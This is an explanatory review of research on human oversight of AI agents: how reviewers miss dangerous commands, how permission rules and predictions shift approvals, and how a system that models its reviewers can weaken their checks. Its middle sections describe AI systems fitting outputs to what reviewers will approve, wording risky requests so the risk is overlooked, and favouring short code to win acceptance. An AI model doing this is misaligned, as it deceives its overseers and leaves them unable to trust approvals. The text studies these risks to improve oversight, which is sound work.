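c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where H is the share of dangerous commands the reviewer rejects and F is the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Suppose H is the 13.6% from the trial and F is the 3% of prompts that users reject in ordinary use. Then z(H) is −1.10 and z(F) is −1.88, so d' is about 0.78 and c about 1.49. A reviewer with this d' who saw one dangerous and one harmless command side by side would pick out the dangerous one 71% of the time. With c at 0, the same reviewer would stop 65% of dangerous commands but also reject 35% of harmless ones. On these figures, the low catch rate comes largely from a strong reluctance to object.

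The calculation gives only a rough estimate because H comes from paid testers in a study and F from users doing their own work. F also includes rejections of harmful commands and of harmless ones the user didn't want. Using the earlier rejection rate of 7% for F would give a d' of 0.38, about half as large.

To interpret the decline within sessions, a designer would need to know how often the testers rejected harmless commands, which Anthropic does not report. The table shows three ways the catch rate could have dropped to 5% later in a session, assuming the testers rejected 3% of harmless commands early on.

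| | Dangerous commands rejected | Harmless commands rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Later, if danger became harder to see | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Later, if testers became less ready to object | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Later, if testers read only 29% of prompts and approved the rest | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |

(In the second row c rises slightly even though testers reject as many harmless commands as before, because c measures the distance from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint moves when they draw closer together.)

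If danger has become harder for testers to see, a clearer description of what each command would destroy might help. If testers have become reluctant to object, making a rejection less disruptive might help. Neither change does much for a tester who has stopped reading. Signal detection theory would describe that tester mainly as more reluctant to object, although their standards for the prompts they did read hadn't changed. Its measures, d' and c, summarise decisions without showing how the person reached them, as do the weighted sums fitted to clinicians.

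In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that the theory suits human oversight because oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors. They extend it to unfair outputs, where a researcher must choose a standard of fairness before counting any detection as correct.

The two numbers can also show differences between reviewers that accuracy does not. Suppose half of all outputs are flawed. One reviewer rejects 80% of the flawed outputs and 40% of the sound ones, while another rejects 60% and 20%. Both are right 70% of the time and have a d' of 1.10, but the second misses twice as many flawed outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the design of an AI system can shift people's thresholds in this way without changing their overall performance. It reports that when the system helped people weigh hypotheses instead of recommending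 an answer, their threshold stayed much the same as without AI.

### The same actions under three arrangements

Yan's experiment on permission policies suggests that reviewers can also change when they see fewer prompts. Its three groups saw the same 18 actions, with the same wording. The first group, of 34 people, approved or refused each action. For the second group, of 44, a language model had allowed 8 of the actions, so participants decided only the other 10. The third group, of 35, wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They then answered any prompts these rules produced.

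The table shows how often participants approved the seven actions that went beyond the task, when a prompt asked them.

| Action | Asked about everything | Asked when the model was unsure | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
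| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Fatigue doesn't explain this pattern, because people with their own rules answered fewer prompts (about 11 on average) than people who decided everything (18). Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already been careful, but the experiment didn't test this.

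Yan describes the comparison of approval rates as exploratory. People in the rules group saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask", so those most opposed to an action may have already blocked it with "never". This selection cannot explain the whole gap. If the 31 actions that rules blocked automatically count as refusals and the 15 that rules allowed count as approvals, 148 of 245 actions went ahead, or 60%. In a comparison planned in advance, Yan also found that the rules group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided everything. The 14.5-point difference from the second group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the results were similar without them.

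A model fitted to one of these groups could fail badly on another. Suppose a model predicts that people will make the first group's majority choice for each action, which was to approve the airport call and refuse the other six actions. Its predictions are right for 71% of the first group's decisions but 49% of the rules group's, because most people in the rules group approved five of the six actions that the model predicts they will refuse.

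A designer who has data from only one arrangement can't detect the problem, because the data don't show what would happen if the arrangement changed. Asking people beforehand what they want doesn't solve this either. In the rules group, participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions that they themselves had earlier said the assistant should never take.

### Taking an AI's advice

Related research studies settings where an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as how often the person follows the AI when the two disagree. They distinguish the loss caused by relying too much or too little from the loss caused by following the AI in the wrong cases, much as signal detection theory distinguishes bias (c) from sensitivity (d').

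Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 90% of the time on 50 of them and 30% of the time on the other 50. Someone who could tell the two kinds apart would follow the AI on the first 50 and their own judgment on the rest, and would be right 45 + 35 = 80 times. A person who follows the AI on a random half of the questions relies on it the ideal amount but is right only 50 times. A person who always follows it relies on it too much but is right 60 times. A designer who looked only at the amount of reliance would correct the person who always follows the AI, even though the one who follows it at random is right less often.

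*Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (Mahmood, Lu and Yin, 2024) assumes that people keep their own answer when their confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise take the AI's. If this is right, the AI's accuracy matters only where people are unsure, so its training should concentrate on those cases. When the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best weight for each training example is 1 minus the person's confidence. An image that people are 90% sure about gets a weight of 0.1, and one that they are 50% sure about gets 0.5.

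Mahmood and colleagues tested this approach with 130 people, who each classified 18 images with an AI's help. Some images showed everyday objects and others showed dog breeds, which people find much harder. The researchers estimated people's confidence about an image from how much participants in an earlier study had agreed on it. They also stopped the AIs' training early so people would have something to contribute.

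| | Accuracy of standard AI | Accuracy of reweighted AI | People with standard AI | People with reweighted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All images | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

People made better decisions with the less accurate AI. It gave worse advice about objects, but they seem to have ignored the bad advice and used its better advice about dogs.

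The experiment shows that an AI trained on the threshold rule can help people, but not that people follow the rule. In the earlier study, people working alone identified 46% of dogs correctly. With either AI, people scored higher than that but lower than the AI itself, so some probably kept their own answers even when unsure. The rule also assumes that bad advice about objects doesn't make people distrust advice about dogs, and 18 images may be too few for distrust to develop.

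Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, replace the strict threshold with a rule in which trust depends on the AI's behaviour. Confident people still keep their own answers. Unsure people follow the AI with probability

r = 1 − (share of confident cases in which the AI contradicts the person)

Suppose people are right half the time when unsure. One AI agrees with them 95% of the time when they are confident and is right 70% of the time when they are unsure. People who use it will be right in 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 69% of the unsure cases. Another AI agrees with them only 60% of the time when they are confident but is right 80% of the time when they are unsure. People who use it will be right in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68% of the unsure cases. The threshold rule would predict 70% and 80%, so a designer who relied on it would choose the second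 AI and get slightly worse decisions.

Under the newer rule, a designer can't measure how much people trust one AI and then assume they will trust an improved version equally. Amin and colleagues propose using two AIs, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and the other trained to be right where people are unsure. The system shows the advice of whichever AI is more confident. On the dog and object images, accuracy was 75.1% with this method, 69.1% with a standard AI, and 70.9% with a single AI trained to suit the rule.

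However, Amin and colleagues ran this test on simulated people who followed their rule. The test shows that two AIs would help people who behave as the rule describes, but provides no evidence that real people do. The method also has a drawback for reviewing, because an AI that agrees with people whenever they are confident won't challenge their confident mistakes. Under the rule, this does no harm, since confident people are assumed to ignore the challenge anyway.

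Models can sometimes predict how people will behave under a new arrangement. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports an online fact-checking experiment that measured how people responded to an AI's predictions, without assuming how they make decisions. The measurements accurately predicted how well people and AI would perform together under policies left out of the fitting. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overrated their own judgment than because they distrusted the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident.

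### Predictions that change what they predict

If people make less effort when an AI is confident, showing them a reviewer model's predictions can change the decisions it is meant to predict. Suppose a coding tool's model predicts that a reviewer will approve each of 1,000 commands, 50 of which are harmful. The reviewer rejects every harmful command they read and approves everything else. Without a label, the reviewer reads half of the commands and rejects 25, so the model is right 97.5% of the time. When the tool labels the commands "usually approved", the reviewer reads only one in ten and rejects 5. The model is then right 99.5% of the time, but 45 harmful commands run instead of 25.

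Retraining can strengthen the effect. Suppose 60% of users approve a certain kind of command when they see no prediction. The tool then begins to display the predicted approval rate p, and people lean towards the majority, so that the actual rate becomes

0.35 + 0.5p

When the tool displays 60%, 65% of users approve. After the designer updates the model, the tool displays 65% and approval rises to 67.5%. With further updates, approval approaches 70%, where the model's prediction is perfectly accurate, but the commands are no safer than when 60% of users approved them.

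Acting on a prediction can also make it false. If a system requests approval only when it predicts a rejection, reviewers may learn that its prompts are serious and read each one closely. They may then approve commands that they would have rejected after a hasty reading.

To measure these effects, a designer can leave the prediction off a random share of prompts. In the example with the label, reviewers would reject 2.5% of unmarked commands and 0.5% of marked ones. Since chance alone decides which commands go unmarked, the difference must come from the label. However, some users then don't get whatever help the prediction gives.

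### Cases that never reach the reviewer

When a system acts on a prediction without asking, it also never gets the answer that would have shown whether the prediction was right. In the rules group of Yan's experiment, 46 of the 245 overreaching actions never reached a person because a rule had already allowed or blocked them. Participants often approved actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, so they might have approved some of the blocked ones too, but we can't tell how many from the data.

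Missing answers also distort the data the system does collect. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day. The reviewer would approve 99% of the 900 routine actions and 60% of the 100 riskier ones, or 95.1% overall. If a designer uses a model to let the routine actions through, the reviewer sees only the risky ones and approves 60% of prompts. A model retrained on these answers alone may underestimate approval of routine actions and cause the system to ask about them again. If the designer keeps the old model, it won't reflect any change in the reviewer's views. For instance, if the reviewer's company forbade one kind of routine action, the system would keep running it.

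The remedy is to show the reviewer some of the hidden cases at random, much as a system with a human in the counterfactual loop occasionally consults its reviewer. Suppose the system asks about one routine action in 50, or 18 a day. Over 50 days the reviewer answers 900 of these prompts and rejects 9. The reviewer also answers 5,000 prompts about risky actions and rejects 2,000. Simply pooling the answers gives a rejection rate of 34%. But each routine answer stands for 50 routine actions, so the designer should count it 50 times:

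(9 × 50 + 2,000) / (45,000 + 5,000) = 4.9%

This matches the true approval rate of 95.1%. The designer can give the answers the same weights when retraining the model.

Adding 18 random prompts a day increases the reviewer's workload by 18%, and the reviewer will approve nearly all of them. If routine approvals make people less attentive, the extra prompts could cause the reviewer to miss more of the harmful actions among the risky ones. Asking about fewer routine actions reduces this risk, but problems then take longer to appear. A reviewer who rejects 1% of routine actions will reject a random case about every five or six days at 18 prompts a day, but only about every 50 days at 2 prompts a day.

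Checking actions that the system blocks automatically is riskier, because a reviewer may approve one by mistake and running it could do harm. The designer could ask for the reviewer's decision without carrying it out, but reviewers who know that nothing will happen may answer differently.

Random checks also can't make an inattentive reviewer's answers more informative. If the reviewer reads only one prompt in ten, 900 random prompts produce about 90 considered decisions and 810 automatic approvals. The sample still accurately measures how often the reviewer approves hidden cases, but most of those approvals provide no evidence about whether the actions were safe.

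## When the system under review models its reviewer

An approval is weak evidence that an action is safe if the reviewer didn't read the prompt, and even a careful reader's approval can be weak evidence if the system has fitted its output to what that reader will approve. Kumar and Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that a system which models people weakens people's ability to check it. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), but most of their argument also applies to narrower systems.

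### The independent-audit argument

In Kumar and Garrabrant's example, an AI system designs the public transport for a new city. Its developers first test it on data for invented cities, some of them quite strange. The resulting designs look reasonable and come with arguments, measurements and other evidence in their favour. The developers must then decide whether to use the system for the real city. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust it more readily if it had produced these designs without a model of people.

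Their argument has four premises:

- What people approve, with limited time and information, sometimes differs from what they would want on reflection.
- The people who check the design have only their own judgment to go by, and no separate measure of whether it is good.
- The system's model of people influences which design it produces.
- A bad design that looks good is easier to find than a good design.

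If all four are true, the design will suit the city in some respects and the reviewers in others. Where the two conflict, the check favours whatever suits the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject. The student's mark measures how well they pass tests, and the higher it gets, the less it shows about how well they know the subject.

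They describe the loss in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a system models people, its output shares more information with its reviewers' judgment, so their check is less independent. Some shared information is harmless, because a competent reviewer should approve a good design. The harmful kind is unrelated to the design's merits. For example, a system might have learned that officials rarely read past the summary.

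A system without a model of people can still end up fooling its reviewers. When developers find a flawed design, they fix the system and try again, and over many rounds they tend to keep versions whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from a model of people, because it acts only when people check and revise the system. A system with such a model can compare every draft with it.

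### The argument in numbers

Suppose the system finds a good design for one city in ten, and reviewers approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 designs, they approve 9 of the 10 good ones and 9 of the 90 bad ones, so an approved design has a 50% chance of being good.

Now suppose that when the system has no good design, it selects the bad one that looks best, and reviewers approve 60% of these. They still approve 9 good designs, but they also approve 54 bad ones, so the probability that an approved design is good falls to 9/63, or 0.14. The reviewers are as careful as before and would still reject 90% of ordinary bad designs.

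If each bad draft has an independent 10% chance of passing review, and the system can predict the reviewers' decisions perfectly, it would not have to search long for one that will pass. Nine drafts give it a 61% chance of having at least one (1 − 0.9⁹ = 0.61), and 30 drafts give it a 96% chance.

A reviewer model can make the check worthless even if the system doesn't search for failures that look good. Suppose the system produces drafts at random, one in ten of them good, and submits the first one it predicts the reviewers will approve. The reviewers then approve every draft they see, and half of those drafts are good, as in the first example. Their check adds nothing because the system has already applied it. If the system had instead used an equally accurate test whose errors were unrelated to the reviewers', half of the submitted drafts would still be good, but the reviewers' check would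 raise the share of good drafts among those approved to 90%.

These calculations leave out the possibility that a model of people helps the system find good designs. If the model raised the share of good designs from 10% to 50%, reviewers would approve 45 good designs and 30 bad ones out of 100, even with 60% of bad designs passing. An approved design would then be good with probability 0.6, higher than without the model. The share of good designs has to exceed 40% for the model to raise this probability.

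Rohin Shah, who also led the research on learning people's biases, made a similar objection. He agreed that making checks less independent increases the risk, but thought this mattered far less than building the system well. However, developers need to know how often the system produces good designs before they can tell whether the trade is worthwhile. They can't work this out from approvals unless they also know how often bad designs pass.

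### Who holds the model

The argument can conflate three arrangements: the designer keeps the reviewer model, gives it to the system, or trains the system on reviewers' approval, from which the system learns about them. The arrangement matters for only one of the four premises, that a model of people influences the output, because the other three depend on the task and the reviewers.

This premise can be false if the designer keeps the model separate from the agent. A permission model might predict which requests a user would approve and decide when to ask, without affecting what the agent proposes. The user's remaining approvals are then as independent of the agent as before. Kumar and Garrabrant write that modelling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change to a system could turn one into the other. One critic replied with the example of a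 police analyst who predicts which crimes detectives will solve. Few people would tell the analyst to stop because the model resembles one for planning the perfect crime. The reply is fair as long as nobody uses the model to choose crimes, but a criminal who obtained it could.

When the designer gives the system a model of its reviewer, the effect depends on the system's goal. A coding assistant with a profile of its programmer could use it to explain a risky command in terms the programmer understands, which would make the approval more informative. It could also use the profile to word the request so that the programmer overlooks the risk. An assistant that is rewarded for approvals has a reason to obscure the risk in this way. One that is rewarded only for code that passes a fixed set of tests has much less reason to, although it may still gain from getting permission to run a command.

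Kumar and Garrabrant worry that if a programming error changed what a system is trying to achieve, a system that contains detailed information about people could do worse things than one without it. In their example, the sign of the objective is reversed. A system meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, while one meant to satisfy people would seek out what they most dislike. OpenAI once made this kind of mistake while training a language model on human ratings. The raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, and after a bug reversed the reward, the model learned to write nothing else. The staff were asleep during the run and noticed only when it had finished.

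Training on approval gives the system information about reviewers and rewards it for using that information, so the premise is true here. The system can do this without anything like a psychological theory. The agent in Road Runner found the blocker's blind spot by trial and error, and a language model can likewise learn which answers raters prefer without representing the raters at all. The designer may not know what the system has learned about reviewers, whereas with a separate permission model, the designer can at least inspect its inputs and test its predictions.

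The system also learns the raters' mistakes, such as those caused by seeing only part of the work. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* found that people's preference scores for language models' answers reflect most important qualities fairly well but under-represent factual accuracy. In some experiments, training a model on human approval made evaluators more likely to accept its wrong answers.

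The designer can recover some independence by choosing auditors who make different mistakes from the raters. If raters spend two minutes on each answer and never check its references, an auditor who checks them can catch errors that training never penalised. This benefit lasts only while the auditor's findings stay out of training, because a system rewarded for passing the audit can start to fit its answers to the auditor as well.

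### Predicted acceptance as a reward

A designer can also select for approval without giving the system any information about reviewers. Mozannar and colleagues' display rule hides suggestions that programmers will probably reject. They also considered using the same kind of prediction to choose which of several suggestions to show. The simplest method is to show the one with the highest predicted chance of acceptance. They suspected this would favour short pieces of code, since the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole.

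Suppose each line of suggested code has an independent 90% chance of being right, and programmers accept a suggestion only if every line is right. They will accept a one-line suggestion 90% of the time and a seven-line one 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). A tool that maximises its acceptance rate will therefore show the one-line suggestion, even though the seven-line one yields more accepted lines on average (3.3 versus 0.9).

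To test their suspicion, Mozannar and colleagues took 164 programming problems, each with a description and a correct solution. They cut off each solution at every possible point and used a model trained on Copilot records to predict which piece programmers would be most likely to accept. Ideally, the top-ranked piece would have been the complete solution. When the model's input included at least the first line of the solution, the top-ranked piece fell within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems, and was a single token (a word, symbol or fragment of one) for at least 40. When the input contained only the description, the top-ranked pieces ranged almost evenly from very short to complete.

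Mozannar and colleagues conclude that using acceptance as a reward can lower the quality of suggestions. However, they measured length, and every piece came from a correct solution, so the experiment directly shows only a preference for incomplete code. They also point out that Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions, which would have influenced the model's training. A test with working programmers would show whether they accept the short pieces more often.

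If reviewers accept short code suggestions more often even when they are less useful, a designer who uses a reviewer model to choose suggestions would not solve the problem by making the model more accurate, because it would correctly predict that preference. The designer would also see the acceptance rate rise as the suggestions became less useful. Choosing suggestions this way doesn't require the code-writing system to have any access to the reviewer model, so keeping the model away from the system doesn't protect the review.

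### What a system without human models would lose

Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on systems that don't model people, but don't claim their argument is decisive. They acknowledge that it is hard to see how to make such a system useful, because people's preferences are the main source of information about what would be useful to them. Written specifications usually leave out something people care about, and nobody knows how to turn a vague request into a correct specification without modelling the person who made it.

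The objection is stronger when stated in terms of information. One bit of information about what people want rules out half of the possible goals, so 20 bits can single out one goal from about a million. A system needs many bits to act well in a complicated situation, and by the time it has them, it has learned a lot about people. A rule such as "avoid large side effects" may make the system safer, but it supplies only a few bits, which aren't enough to specify what the system should build.

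Shah's second objection concerns human oversight of a system's reasoning. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) contains a conversation between the two researchers and Shah's summary of it. Shah argues that when people assess how a system reasons, the system is likely to learn about them in order to satisfy them. Avoiding human models therefore also means giving up this oversight, which might have made the system much safer. In the transport example, developers would lose the chance to correct a bad line of reasoning during training and would have to judge the finished design.

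Other critics doubt that anyone could remove human models completely. A transport system is for people, so its designer has to consider when they travel and how far they will walk. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever chose it. A measure of side effects has to ignore most physical changes, such as the movement of air molecules, and people's interests determine which changes count. One critic suggested that only something like quantum field theory might be free of human concepts.

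The audit argument depends on what information a system contains about its auditors, so the system can still have human concepts. A model of when passengers travel, for example, contains plenty of information about people but doesn't reveal which flaws an official will overlook. The two kinds of information overlap more in tasks such as writing a speech, where the audience and the reviewers may respond to the same things.

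Reviewers of transport designs may also have a separate measure of quality, contrary to one of the premises. They could simulate a week of traffic and measure travel times and delays. Suppose the simulation passes 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones, and its errors are unrelated to how a design looks. Of the 9 good and 54 bad designs that the reviewers approved, about 8.1 good ones and 5.4 bad ones would pass. This raises the probability that a design is good from 0.14 to 0.6, provided that the system hasn't also selected its designs to pass the simulation. Many other tasks, such as giving wise advice, have no such measure because nobody can simulate the quality of the result.

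### Testing with distorted approval

Another reply proposes an experiment. Developers can't compare a system's output directly with what people would want on ideal reflection, but they can create a similar gap on purpose. They train the system on a distorted version of someone's approval, then check whether that person finds the results acceptable when judging without the distortion. For example, a person could judge outputs very quickly or while drunk, and later review the results slowly and sober. A friend could also try to work out the person's preferences from gestures alone, or developers could use software to add errors to the ratings. If the system avoids seriously bad results in all these tests, it may also avoid them when ordinary approval differs from what people really want.

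Suppose developers train an AI system that designs transport on two-minute judgments, and it produces 100 designs that pass a two-minute review. The developers then review each design for a full day and reject 30. Optimising for a hasty reviewer has produced at least 30 designs that a more careful one would reject. If they reject only one, training on hasty judgments seems to have done little harm to the designs.

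The test is practical because it needs no theory of what people really want. But it can reveal only flaws that the slower review catches. A design that will fail in ten years for a reason neither the hasty nor the careful reviewer understands will pass both reviews. Adding random errors to the ratings is a particularly weak version of the test, because random errors partly cancel out over many ratings, whereas a blind spot that all reviewers share shifts every rating in the same direction.

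### The later exchange between Garrabrant and Shah

By the time of the conversation that Bensinger published, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed. The original essay was mostly about judging a system's outputs, but he was now more concerned with observing its internal workings. He thought that after perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might be able to tell whether a very capable system was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was doing so honestly or to manipulate them. Researchers might therefore be able to enforce a ban on all thinking about people, but not a ban on manipulation alone.

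He compared this to a method for making credit scores fairer, in which developers check whether they can infer an applicant's race from a neural network's last layer, then train the network to prevent it. The system he had in mind would need something similar but much better for thoughts about people, and he said researchers didn't yet have the right concept. Ordinary mutual information is too hard to calculate. Training a system against such a detector could also recreate the original problem, because it would favour systems whose thoughts about people escape detection.

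Shah's main claim was that how much a system learns about people depends far more on its task than on the source of its feedback. A system that designs transistors will learn mostly about transistors even if people rate its work, while one that sells products has to learn about people whoever rates it. During the conversation he accepted that feedback on a system's reasoning is an exception, because it reflects the people who give it. Feedback on results can be nearly independent of people, for instance when a program measures how fast a transistor switches. He guessed, with a figure he admitted was made up, that feedback on reasoning might increase a physics system's information about people tenfold. For a sales system, he thought the increase might be about 1%.

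Garrabrant acknowledged that leaving human models out of a system has its own danger. If people didn't guide how the system reasons, developers would have to let it find its own methods through a broad search, as evolution does, and they might not understand the result. He wasn't sure whether this was riskier than human guidance. Because the dangers are so different, he wanted researchers to work on both, especially since few were studying systems without human models.

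Shah still preferred to improve human oversight, which he considered at least a hundred times as likely to lead to a workable plan. He also thought a system's ignorance of people would offer less protection the more capable the system was. A system somewhat more capable than a person probably couldn't carry out a plan against people it knew nothing about. A far more capable one might start studying the world to gain more resources, and quickly learn about people in the process.

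Shah favoured directing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. On his account, programming is probably closer to engineering, since a coding assistant mostly needs to know about code. The choice of feedback could then greatly affect how much the assistant learns about its reviewer. A designer could train it mainly on whether its programs work and keep the programmer's approvals for checking it afterwards. Automated tests miss some faults, and the programmer's approval would be better evidence about those faults if the assistant had never learned what that programmer tends to approve.

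## How reviewer models are tested

A reviewer model that is right 85% of the time may be excellent or useless, depending on how often a simple guess would be right. Even a model that beats guessing may give unreliable probabilities, predict poorly for people who weren't in its training data, or bring no benefit when a system acts on its predictions. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so a designer has to know which tests matter for the intended use.

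### Beating a simple guess

Guo and colleagues tested their model of web users on 251 steps kept out of its training data. Users had intervened at 37 of these steps. At each step, the model had to choose between asking the user and letting the agent continue. The table compares some of the methods they tried, with counts calculated from their published percentages.

| Method | Interventions caught (of 37) | False alarms | Steps right | F1 score |
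|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict an intervention | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always predict an intervention | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| Gemma 27B before training | 34 | 187 | 23.9% | 0.264 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.302 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples | 21 | 74 | 64.1% | 0.318 |

The best trained model, a version of Google's Gemma 27B, predicted correctly at 214 steps. A program that never predicts an intervention would score the same, because the trained model's 8 false alarms cancel out its 8 correct warnings.

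The F1 score ignores the steps at which a model correctly predicts that nothing will happen. It combines precision, the share of predicted interventions that took place, with recall, the share of actual interventions that the model predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The trained Gemma model had a precision of 8/16 = 0.5 and a recall of 8/37 = 0.216, giving an F1 of 0.302. This was better than either simple guess, though always predicting an intervention scores 0.257. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher than Gemma without any training on the users' data.

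Guo and colleagues report that training improved prediction by 61.4 to 63.4%, measured in percentage points of step accuracy. Gemma rose from 23.9% to 85.3%, and a smaller model, LLaVA 8B, rose from 18.3% to 81.7%. Both started far below the simple guess. Untrained Gemma predicted an intervention at nearly every step, so much of its gain came from learning that interventions are rare. LLaVA's published figures are consistent only if it often gave neither of the two permitted answers, so some of its gain may have come from learning to answer in the right form.

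Accuracy and F1 both leave out how much each kind of mistake matters. Suppose each question to the user adds a penalty of 1, and each intervention the system fails to anticipate adds a penalty of m. On these 251 steps, the total penalty is 16 + 29m for the trained Gemma model, 95 + 16m for Gemini, 37m for never asking, and 251 for asking at every step. Never asking has the lowest penalty when m is below 2, the trained model when m is between 2 and about 6, Gemini when m is between about 6 and 10, and asking at every step when m is higher. A designer who knows roughly how large m is can therefore choose between these methods. Accuracy alone would never lead a designer to choose Gemini.

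The test is also small, with 37 interventions. A model that caught 8 of them could plausibly have a true catch rate from 11% to 37%, and the real uncertainty is larger because many steps came from the same tasks and people.

### Scoring the timing

A warning one step early may be nearly as useful as one at the right moment, so Guo and colleagues also devised a timing score. For each real intervention, the score starts with 1 if the model flagged exactly that step and 0 if it did not. It then subtracts 0.2 × d² for every earlier false alarm, where d is the number of steps between the false alarm and the intervention. The same S-shaped function that appears in the noisy-rational rule turns the result x into a score:

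timing score = [1 / (1 + exp(−x))] / 0.731

Dividing by 0.731 gives a perfect prediction a score of 1. A model that flags the right step after one false alarm two steps earlier has x = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and scores 0.75. If the false alarm comes three steps earlier instead, x is −0.8 and the score drops to 0.42.

The trained Gemma model averaged 0.303, barely ahead of the 0.293 that Claude Sonnet 4 scored without training. Under the formula, however, a model that never predicts an intervention has no false alarms to subtract, so x is 0 and the score is 0.68, more than twice the best model's. Guo and colleagues report a score of 0 for such a model, so they must have applied another rule that the formula leaves out. Without knowing that rule, other researchers can't tell how good a score of 0.303 is.

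### How much better a model could be

Beating a guess doesn't show how much room for improvement remains. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure for this, which they call completeness:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − error of the best possible rule)

The best possible rule is the one that makes the fewest errors using the same information as the model. Completeness is 0 for a model that does no better than the guess and 1 for a model that does as well as the best possible rule. A model can make large errors and still be nearly complete. One well-known theory of how people value lotteries is 95% complete on the data that Fudenberg and colleagues used, although its predictions often miss by a lot because people's valuations vary so much. The best model they tried for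 how people imitate random sequences is only 24% complete.

The trained web model and the naive guess each get 37 of 251 steps wrong. The model's completeness, measured by step accuracy, is therefore 0, regardless of how good the best possible rule is.

Disagreement among reviewers limits how accurately even the best rule can predict their choices. Take again the raters who each pick the more popular of two answers with probability 0.84. A naive guess is wrong half the time, and the best rule that uses no information about the individual rater is wrong 16% of the time. A model that is right on 75% of comparisons then has a completeness of (0.50 − 0.25) / (0.50 − 0.16), or 0.74. If the benchmark were perfect prediction, the same model would score only 0.50.

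Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best possible error with a lookup table, which records the best prediction for each distinct case. This works only with many decisions about the same case. Guo and colleagues couldn't have used it, because each of their users met a different sequence of pages. To use it, they would have had to show many people the same recorded steps. If 50 people watched an agent reach one step and 10 intervened, any rule based only on the step would be wrong at least 20% of the time there.

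Step accuracy is a poor measure of error for rare decisions. Suppose users intervene at 5% of ordinary steps and 25% of awkward ones, and both kinds are equally common. The best prediction at every step is then "no intervention", so even a perfect model is right 85% of the time, the same as the naive guess, and completeness is 0/0.

A designer can avoid this by scoring probabilities, for example with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an intervention, 0 for none). Always predicting 15% gives an average error of 0.1275, and predicting 5% and 25% for the right steps gives 0.1175. A model that predicts 10% and 20% for those steps has an error of 0.12. It achieves 0.0075 of the possible 0.01 reduction in error, so its completeness is 0.75, but its step accuracy doesn't reflect this progress. The same could be true to some extent of the trained Gemma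 model, but Guo and colleagues collected only yes-or-no answers from it.

A designer can also use completeness to decide how to improve predictions. If completeness is low, a better model could make more use of the existing data. If it is close to 1, only new information will help, such as the programmers' own labels in the study by Mozannar and colleagues.

However, a model can score highly just because it is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) recommends also measuring a model's restrictiveness, meaning how many conceivable patterns of behaviour it rules out. If the designer can choose a separate utility difference for every case, the noisy-rational rule can match any set of approval rates between 0 and 1, so a perfect fit would not be evidence that reviewers follow the rule.

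### Adopt, modify or reject

Many reviewers have more options than intervening or not. In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations working with AI agents, mainly Claude, on problems from their own jobs. Two annotators labelled 692 responses to the agents' outputs. The professionals adopted the output unchanged in 65.9% of cases, modified it in 19.1% and rejected it in 15.0%.

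The researchers gave language models video of the work up to the moment the agent delivered its output and had them forecast the reviewer's response. They calculated F1 for each of the three possible responses and averaged the scores. Always guessing "adopt" averages 0.265, because it scores 0.794 for adoptions and 0 for the other two responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.391 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.492. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.513, but the researchers tested it on only about half the cases to save money.

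All three models did better than the guess, mostly by identifying some of the modified and rejected outputs, though none matched the guess's score on adoptions. Rejections remained hard to forecast. Claude's F1 for them was 0.25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted adoption for 71% of the outputs that people went on to reject. An agent relying on Gemini's forecasts would usually deliver unwanted outputs without asking first.

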